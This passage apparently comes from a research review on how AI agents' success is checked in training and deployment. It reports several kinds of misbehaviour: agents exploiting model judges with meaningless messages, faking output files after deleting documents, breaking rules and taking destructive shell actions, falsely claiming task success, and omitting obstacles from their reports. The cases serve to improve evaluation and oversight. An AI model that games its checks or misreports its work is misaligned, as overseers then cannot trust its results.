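| (Before training) | | 0.731 |
| All the relevant features and no others | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| The relevant features, with no penalty for others | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| The correct decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with the two checks that ignored irrelevant features. In one case, it cited eight features when three had determined the decision. An agent could exploit partial match in WebArena with the same kind of padding.

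The check that scored only the decision failed differently, because almost every explanation contained the right decision and got the full reward. In 137 of the 150 training steps, all the runs got the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from. Random errors weakened the learning, but flaws did no visible harm when better explanations still ranked above worse ones.

In ten further runs with other models and settings, the check for enough features always led to a lower true score than the exact check, by a clear margin in seven. The gap varied too much to use as a forecast. Web runs are also much longer than these explanations, and a web agent may be less likely to find a shortcut by chance.

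### Exploits in agent environments

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest example of an agent learning to exploit a check. The benchmark simulates a phone with email, a calendar, shopping and other apps. Its check compares every change the agent makes with a list of expected changes. Values such as an email's identifier must match exactly, and a language model judges whether free text has the right meaning.

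When the researchers used this check as a training reward, the agent learned to exploit the language model judge on search tasks by sending the user meaningless messages that the judge wrongly accepted. Search tasks were especially vulnerable because the only expected change is the final message, so the verdict depended almost entirely on the judge. The exploit stopped after the researchers added a check on the message's style. Their brief account gives no rates, so it shows that an agent can find such a weakness but not how often this happens.

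Studies of mathematics training have found similar behaviour. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge tended to accept phrases that usually introduce an argument, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of one such phrase. In another, five of the ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

An agent may also try to satisfy a check and fail. *Tmax* (2026) describes two cases in which a command-line agent did this after reinforcement learning. Both runs scored 0. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand, reasoning that the evaluation probably looked at the final state. Two cases are weak evidence that training caused the behaviour, but they show an agent taking a state-based check into account without having seen its code.

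### Rules that the reward leaves out

Even a check that makes no errors can reward bad habits if it does not cover something the user cares about. In the earlier shop example, the agent must confirm a customer's identity before cancelling an order, but the check examines only the order. Suppose an agent that obeys the rule succeeds 60% of the time, and one that skips it succeeds 65% of the time because it has fewer steps to get wrong. With a recall of 90% and a false-pass rate of 5%, the expected rewards are 56% and 60%. Training will favour the agent that breaks the rule, and better recall would widen the gap.

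Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained agents on simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks. The tasks had rules that didn't affect success, such as not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. Episodes without a violation were already rare at the start of training, so the outcome reward mainly failed to correct an existing habit.

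Li and Shi's remedy is a second reward that applies to individual actions. Fixed code subtracts a penalty when the agent breaks a rule and adds a small credit when it does what the rule requires, such as checking a customer's identity. With both rewards, the agents still solved most of the tasks, and almost none of their episodes contained a violation.

They also ran a test on TerminalBench, whose tasks require real shell commands. The rules there forbade destructive actions, such as deleting a database.

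| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The difference in tasks solved is well within the variation between training runs. But the agent was so weak at these tasks that the test can't show whether the penalty would reduce a stronger agent's success.

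A penalty must be combined with an outcome reward. When Li and Shi trained agents on the penalty alone, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. The penalty also covers only rules that someone has written as code. A judge that looks for side effects, such as the Universal Verifier from Rosset and colleagues, could cover more, but the agent might learn to exploit it.

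#### When a compliance filter adds nothing

When agents are trained by imitation, an obvious remedy is to keep only runs that both succeeded and obeyed the rules. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses banking, travel and office tools and some of the material it reads contains malicious instructions. Fixed code checked each of the assistant's tool calls against written rules, such as one that allows payments only to recipients the user has named.

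Yu also tried preference training, which shows the model a good and a bad run of the same task and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one. The good runs were always successful and compliant, and Yu varied only the choice of bad runs. The table shows how often the assistant attempted a forbidden call on new tasks.

| Training | Runs with a forbidden call |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
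| Imitation of successful runs | 30.8% |
| Imitation of successful, compliant runs | 28.8% |
| Preference training against failed runs with no forbidden call | 31.9% |
| Preference training against any failed runs | 20.2% |
| Preference training against runs with a forbidden call | 10.3% |

The filter improved on plain imitation by only 2 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Most of the successful runs already obeyed the rules, so the filtered and unfiltered examples were nearly the same. The filter can't help when every successful run obeys the rules, because it removes nothing. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, nearly all successful runs obeyed the encoded rules.

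The rule-checker was much more useful for choosing bad examples. Only 113 pairs of runs were enough to reduce the share of runs with forbidden calls to 10.3% and the share with successful attacks from 12.4% to 0.5%. Bad examples chosen by an attack detector stopped the attacks just as well but left forbidden calls in 22.0% of runs, because the detector ignored violations that didn't complete an attack.

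Yu's second condition for informative verdicts is that the restricted actions must appear in both permitted and forbidden situations. If every payment in the training runs is forbidden, the agent may learn never to pay anyone. Something similar may have happened in the travel tasks, where one trained model's success on tasks that required the assistant to change something fell from 64.3% to zero. This loss did not show in the average over all three sets of tasks, because success on such tasks rose in the office set and stayed the same in banking.

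### Studies that vary the check for computer-use agents

Very few studies train web agents with different checks and compare their behaviour. Several recent experiments on desktops and phones do compare rewards, and one includes browser tasks, so Gupta and Joshi go too far when they write that training studies of this kind do not yet exist for agents.

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on OSWorld tasks in a browser, a presentation program and the operating system. The reward came either from OSWorld's checks or from one of three model judges. OSWorld's checks then scored all the trained agents on new tasks.

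| Source of the reward | UI-TARS, all tasks | UI-TARS, browser | Qwen3-VL, all tasks | Qwen3-VL, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's checks | 22.9% | 12.8% | 30.2% | 14.5% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 13.9% | 25.1% | 14.2% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 10.1% | 25.6% | 11.0% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 16.2% | 31.6% | 20.6% |

Agents trained on SeekJudge's verdicts scored 3.3 points higher on average than agents trained on OSWorld's checks, even though the final scores came from OSWorld's checks. The difference is 2.9 times its standard error. On the training tasks the order was reversed, with the Qwen agent scoring 56% after training on OSWorld's checks and 49% after training on SeekJudge's verdicts.

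Agents trained on OSWorld's checks may have learned quirks of particular checks that didn't carry over to new tasks, or they may have memorised solutions, since there were only 12 to 24 training tasks of each kind. The final scores can't separate these explanations, and a shortcut that also worked on the new tasks would count as a success. SeekJudge also gives partial credit, which provides more information than a pass or fail. When Wan and colleagues removed the partial credit in one setting, the agent trained with SeekJudge still scored 35.9% on new tasks, compared with 30.4% for the agent trained on OSWorld's checks.

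SeekJudge's higher recall may help explain its better training results, although the partial credit may also explain some of the advantage. On the runs in AgentRewardBench, SeekJudge and OS-Themis have almost the same precision (74% and 73%), but SeekJudge's recall is 79% and OS-Themis's is 42%. Their false-pass rates work out at about 10% and 6%, so t − f is 0.69 for SeekJudge and 0.37 for OS-Themis. SeekJudge therefore gives the stronger signal despite its extra false passes.

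Li, Wu and colleagues, who developed OS-Themis, argue that once recall is high enough, it is worth giving up a little of it for better precision. In their experiments on phone agents, training with OS-Themis beat training with an earlier judge by 5.2 points for one model and 3.0 for another. But with the same underlying model, OS-Themis had both higher precision and higher recall than the earlier judge on their test set, so the comparison doesn't test whether giving up recall for precision helps.

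Other studies agree that the quality of the reward matters:

- Cui and colleagues trained the same desktop agent with several model judges. All of them improved on its initial 22.4%, and the best raised it to 34.3%, almost 4 points above the next best.
- In *GSAR* (2026), a judge with few false fails but many false passes gave phone agents overly generous rewards during training, and the resulting agents were less reliable.
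- *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) reports the best results with rewards that correct for the judge's known error rates. The agent's success on OSWorld rose from 28.3% to 43.2%.

A simple correction of this kind replaces the reward r with (r − f)/(t − f), which has an expected value of p. It works only if the check's errors are unrelated to the agent's behaviour. A shortcut that reliably passes the check can still earn as much corrected reward as completing the task.

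There is even less evidence from websites. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) studies web agents on artificial sites and finds that they learn better when developers verify that tasks are feasible and that the recorded state is correct. That experiment changes the reliability of the whole environment, not just the check. Wan and colleagues knew of no earlier study that replaced a benchmark's own check with a model judge and compared the resulting agents. Most of these experiments score the trained agents with a benchmark's own checks, so they can show that a better reward raises the official score, but not how many of the new passes are tasks the agent actually completed.

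### Testing a check before training

Developers can easily find some of a check's errors before an agent learns to exploit them. They can take a run with a known verdict, alter it and see whether the check responds correctly. If the task is to buy a red blanket, a run altered to reach the product through the search box should still pass. The check should fail runs altered to stop before checkout or order the wrong colour.

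Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied this method to checks of mathematics answers, program code and calls to software tools. One deliberately weak check tested only whether a tool call contained the required fields, and it accepted 87% of the incorrect calls. Ray then added tests one at a time:

| Test added | Incorrect calls accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Correct tool | 75% |
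| Correct values | 37% |
| No extra fields | 25% |
| No duplicate fields | 12% |
| Exact format | 0% |

But the set contained no correct calls, so a check that rejected everything would also have scored 0%. In another of Ray's tests, an existing program for validating such calls rejected all 80 incorrect calls because it couldn't read any of them. A useful test therefore also needs altered runs that are still correct. Otherwise a developer might remove false passes by adding false fails, which would make any remaining shortcut more attractive to the agent.

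Froger and colleagues tested Gaia2's check with both kinds of alteration. They noted that such tests catch only the problems a developer has thought of, and that altered runs may not resemble what agents really do, so they also labelled 450 real runs by hand. The check agreed with 98% of the labels, with a precision of 99% and a recall of 95%. A language model that judged each run in one step, using the same criteria, had a precision of only 53%. But the agents in these runs hadn't trained against the check, so the 99% doesn't show how precise the check would be on runs by agents that had.

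Developers can also test a check by comparing its scores with those of an independent judge. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), a strong model attempts each new training task several times, and both the task's checking program and a model judge score the attempts. If their average scores differ too much, the check goes back for repair. This comparison can reveal an overly narrow check or an unclear instruction. It is less likely to reveal a shortcut, because a capable model that is trying to do the task has little reason to use one.

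Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before the training run and counted those that passed the short test suite but failed the longer one. These counts predicted fairly well which tasks would produce false passes during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often a flawed check ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether its scores tended to be too high. These measurements, together with a short trial to see how often every run got the full reward, predicted which kind of failure would follow, but not how bad it would be.

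A more demanding test is to ask strong agents to cheat. In an audit from *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models tried to pass 1,860 terminal tasks without doing the work or seeing the checks' code. They succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Because the agents were told to cheat, these rates measure how many checks are vulnerable, not how often ordinary training would find the weaknesses. The agents often found several exploits for the same task, so a developer who blocks one has to search again for others. The developer also has to confirm that legitimate runs still pass after each repair.

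A check that is accurate before training may become less accurate later because the agent's outputs change. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a check that worked without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong outputs but only 17% of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring false passes and false fails on the agent's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. For a web agent, people would have to review a sample of its passed and failed runs each time.

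## Judging success in deployment, where there is no answer key

Suppose a user asks an agent to return a pair of shoes to an online shop and get the money back. In a benchmark, the task's author would have set up the order, decided what the shop's records should contain afterwards and written a check. The company that operates the agent has none of this. The request doesn't say whether the user would accept store credit. The correct end state also depends on facts that nobody has looked up, such as whether the return period is over. If it is, even a perfect run ends without a refund. The operator usually can't query the shop's database, and it can't reset the site and try again, because a second attempt would be a second real refund request.

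Human review is also harder in deployment. A live page may have changed by the next day, so a reviewer depends on whatever the operator recorded during the run. Even with a complete recording, the reviewer would have to ask the user whether store credit would have been acceptable instead of a refund.

### The signals that remain

An operator can still collect some cheap evidence about each run:

| Signal | What it suggests | One way it can mislead |
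|---|---|---|
| A confirmation page | The shop accepted a request | The agent returned the wrong pair of shoes |
| A new record, such as a return in the user's account | The shop stored the request | The shop later cancels the return because the agent never passed on the postage label |
| The agent's closing message | The agent considers the task finished | The agent misread an error page |
| No complaint from the user | The user is satisfied | The user hasn't noticed that the refund never arrived |

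Combining the signals is of limited help because a single mistake can leave all of them indicating success. If the agent sends back the wrong shoes, the shop still shows a confirmation page and creates a record, the agent reports success, and the user may not notice for days.

Complaints are more useful for discovering a problem than for measuring it. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models in November 2026 with strong benchmark results, but early testers said the models declared tasks complete too soon (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI believed that some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements. Calculating a failure rate from such reports would require knowing how many tasks the testers tried.

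OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring full runs, including the model's reasoning, for misbehaviour. But an agent can behave well and still fail its task, for example by finding the wrong shoes.

### Failures the agent doesn't notice

How reliable an agent's closing message is depends on whether the agent notices its own failures. In *Agent-E*, Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues (2024) distinguished the failures a web agent noticed from those it missed when they tested it on WebVoyager's 643 tasks. Five people ran the tasks, judged whether each had succeeded and wrote down a reason for every failure. The agent completed 73.2% of the tasks and failed about 170.

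A failure is "self-aware" if the agent reports it, for example by explaining that GitHub's rate limits stopped its search. In an "oblivious" failure, the agent doesn't realise that it gave a wrong answer or put the wrong product in the cart. An operator can respond to a self-aware failure by asking the user for help, but an oblivious one looks like a success.

Abuelsaad and colleagues expected that a language model could easily take over sorting failures into these two kinds. That may be true, but their reviewers had already identified the failed runs. An operator has to find the oblivious failures among all the runs in which the agent reports success.

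#### How often agents claim success after failing

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often an agent claims to have completed a task that it failed, which is called a *false success*. A corrupt success, by contrast, is a run that passes but breaks a rule or misinforms the customer. The main data are 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench's public leaderboard, by eight models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

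τ²-bench's own check had failed 1,730 of these runs. Advani sorted them by searching the agent's last message for certain phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "you're all set" counted as claims of success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as admissions of failure. A message with both kinds of phrase, or neither, was ambiguous.

| Tasks | Runs | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Ambiguous |
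|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs, so the "claimed success" column is the false-pass rate of the closing message. An operator who believed every claim would pass 45% of the failed airline runs. Because these agents usually succeeded, failed runs that claimed success made up only about 6% of all runs, and about 10% of the airline and retail runs.

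False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in its false successes it tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also inspect and change the shared state, so a customer whose phone still has no signal can tell the agent. This may explain why false success was so rare there. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because the telecom tasks differ from the rest in other ways too and produced just 15 false successes. If the hypothesis is right, false success should be less common when users can see the result immediately than when they have to wait a week for a refund.

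The 36% may be somewhat too high. A phrase like "has been cancelled" can be true even in a failed run, such as when the agent cancelled one order correctly but forgot another. τ²-bench also marks some successful runs as failures, such as the one where the agent correctly added up the cost of a customer's remaining flights, and any claim of success in such a run would be wrongly counted as false. A manual review of 200 runs agreed with the automatic labels for closing messages in 91.5% of cases, but it did not test τ²-bench's verdicts.

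#### Weaker agents on AppWorld

Advani also used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in email, payment, music and shopping apps. Its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so the labels don't depend on the wording of a message. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished, so their reports carried no information. The other two designs explicitly reported an outcome in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those (75.8%) they reported "success".

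By Advani's counts, these two designs claimed success 2,014 times, and about 71% of those claims were false. On τ²-bench, if every successful run also ended with a claim of success, only about 7% of the claims would be false. The models on AppWorld were much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and they failed far more often. The precision of a closing message, like that of a fixed check, therefore depends heavily on how good the agent is.

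When agents failed a task and explicitly reported an outcome, they claimed success more often on AppWorld's easiest tasks (88%) than on its hardest (70%). On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had typically made fewer calls to the apps than agents that reported failure.

#### Why model judges missed them

Advani tested whether five model judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) could spot false claims of success in about 300 τ²-bench runs. The measure was AUROC, which is how often a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%.

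| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 49% | 58% |
| The conversation without the last message | 52% | 64% |
| The conversation and a checklist | 49% | 58% |
| User requests and tool records only | 55% | 61% |
| The conversation and the official task specification | 53% | 63% |

The 64% was the best result for any judge. Claude did better without the agent's last message, which fits Advani's explanation that confident language misleads judges. The judges also rated false successes as more complete than admitted failures, although the agent had failed in both. But confident language can't be the whole explanation, because the judges did badly even when they saw none of the agent's messages. A judge without a specification may also not know exactly which change the customer was entitled to.

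These results look much worse than the earlier ones for judges of web agents, partly because this test is made harder by excluding failures that the agent reports, which are the easiest to recognise. The judges here also had no screenshots, and none of them is a current model. The results are good evidence that a plain prompt to an older model is a poor way to find false successes, but weaker evidence against a judge that can inspect the stored state.

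#### A simple classifier

Advani proposes an alternative, a classifier that takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge. It learns from labelled runs which words and word pairs tend to occur in false successes, without reconstructing what happened in the run. On tasks that were not in its training data, it ranked the false success as more suspicious in about 83% of pairs. A language model with 184 million parameters, trained on the same labels, did no better.

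The classifier is meant to choose runs for people to review. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The corresponding figure for the best judge was 13%.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test but about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect method that flagged a tenth of the runs in the judge's test would have found only about 22% of the false successes. If false successes had made up 7% of the runs in both tests, the judge would have found roughly 16% of them, still a far smaller share than the classifier found.

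More seriously, the 72% probably comes from a test in which the classifier had already seen other runs of the same tasks. The triage figures imply an AUROC above 90%, compared with 83% for new tasks. An operator whose users keep asking for new things should expect to find fewer than 72%.

The classifier also transfers poorly between domains. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 69%. Adding 100 labelled false successes and 100 admitted failures from the new domain raised it to 83%. But if false successes make up a tenth of all runs, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen runs to find 100.

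On AppWorld, the classifier reached 95% using only the sequence of calls to the apps. But it was separating false claims of success from admitted failures, which an operator can do by reading the agent's report. The test doesn't show that the classifier could tell false claims of success from true ones.

### Obstacles the agent doesn't mention

An agent's closing message can mislead by omission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to the system card's summary, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the models otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

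Suppose a user asks an agent for the total of a supplier's twelve monthly invoices, and the page for March doesn't load. If the agent adds up the other eleven and replies "The invoices I found come to $8,400", the reply is true, but the user will probably take this as the total for the year. If an operator counts every run without a reported problem as a success, an agent that stops reporting problems will appear to improve.

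### Correcting a signal with reviewed runs

An operator can estimate the success rate from an imperfect signal as long as it knows how often the signal is wrong, which it can learn by having people review a modest sample of runs.

Suppose an operator counts a run as passed if it ends on a confirmation page. The earlier formula for the reported success rate then applies, q = tp + f(1 − p), where q is the share of runs that pass, t the signal's recall, f its false-pass rate and p the unknown true success rate. Solving for p gives

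p = (q − f) / (t − f)

To find t and f, reviewers judge 300 randomly chosen runs without knowing which ones passed:

| | Really succeeded | Really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation page | 190 | 20 | 210 |
| No confirmation page | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 300 |

The confirmation page appeared at the end of 190 of the 200 successful runs, a recall of 0.95, and 20 of the 100 failed runs, a false-pass rate of 0.20. If 70% of the operator's 10,000 runs that month ended on a confirmation page, the true success rate is about (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.67, about three percentage points lower than the raw rate.

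Reviewers have to read a random sample of runs. If they read only the runs that users complained about, they will see too many failures and miss failures that nobody noticed. If they read only the runs that passed, they can't learn how many successes the signal misses.

#### How uncertain the estimate is

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because t and f are themselves estimates. For reasonably large samples, the variance of p is approximately

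Var(p) ≈ [Var(q) + p² Var(t) + (1 − p)² Var(f)] / (t − f)²

In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 62 to 71%. Most of the uncertainty comes from f, since only 100 of the reviewed runs were failures. Logging another 10,000 runs would hardly narrow the interval, because q is already precise.

The 300 reviewed runs also give an estimate on their own. Reviewers judged 200 of them successful, which is 67% with an interval of 61 to 72%, so the formula has added little. When the reviewed runs come from the same month as the rest, a better method is to use the success rates of the passed and failed runs separately:

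p = 0.70 × 190/210 + 0.30 × 10/90 = 0.67

This narrows the interval to about 63 to 70%, a width that would otherwise take about 700 reviewed runs. Reviewing 300 runs would cost $360 at the earlier estimate of $1.20 per run for two reviewers.

The formula with t and f is more useful for later months. Suppose users start asking for harder tasks and the share of runs that pass falls to 60%. If t and f haven't changed, the true success rate is about 53%. Reusing the old success rates of passed and failed runs would give 59%, which is too high because precision falls along with the success rate.

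A poor signal makes the correction unstable because the formula divides by t − f. In the example, a one-point error in q becomes a 1.3-point error in p. If an operator relied on the closing messages of an agent like Qwen3-Max-Thinking, f would be about 0.79. Even if t were 0.95, a one-point error in q would then become an error of about six points in p. The estimate is negative if q is below f and exceeds 100% if q is above t. Either result is a sign that t or f is wrong or that the samples are too small.

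These intervals don't account for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers mislabelled 6% of runs at random, the estimate would settle at about 65% no matter how many runs they read.

#### When to measure again

The values of t and f apply to one signal, used with one agent on a particular mix of sites and tasks. If any of these changes, the correction can become wrong without any visible sign.

Suppose the operator switches to a new model and the share of runs that end on a confirmation page rises from 70% to 75%. Using the old values of t and f, the operator would estimate that the true success rate rose from 67% to 73%. But the new model may reach the confirmation page with the wrong item more often, so that 40% of its failures pass. The true rate would then be (0.75 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 64%, and the operator would have mistaken a small decline for an improvement. False-pass rates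 can differ far more than this between models, as the 13% and 79% in Advani's study did. A model judge's error rates can also change with the agent it judges, so it has the same problem.

A change to a site can also cause an error in the other direction. If a shop replaces its confirmation page with a pop-up that the operator's code sometimes misses, recall might fall from 95% to 80%. The agent still succeeds in 67% of runs, but only 60% now pass the check, and an estimate using the old values puts the success rate at 53%. The operator might then spend weeks looking for a fault in an agent that hasn't changed.

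A new random sample after each model update or major site change would reveal both errors. Small regular samples are also useful, because shops redesign their sites without telling the companies whose agents visit them.
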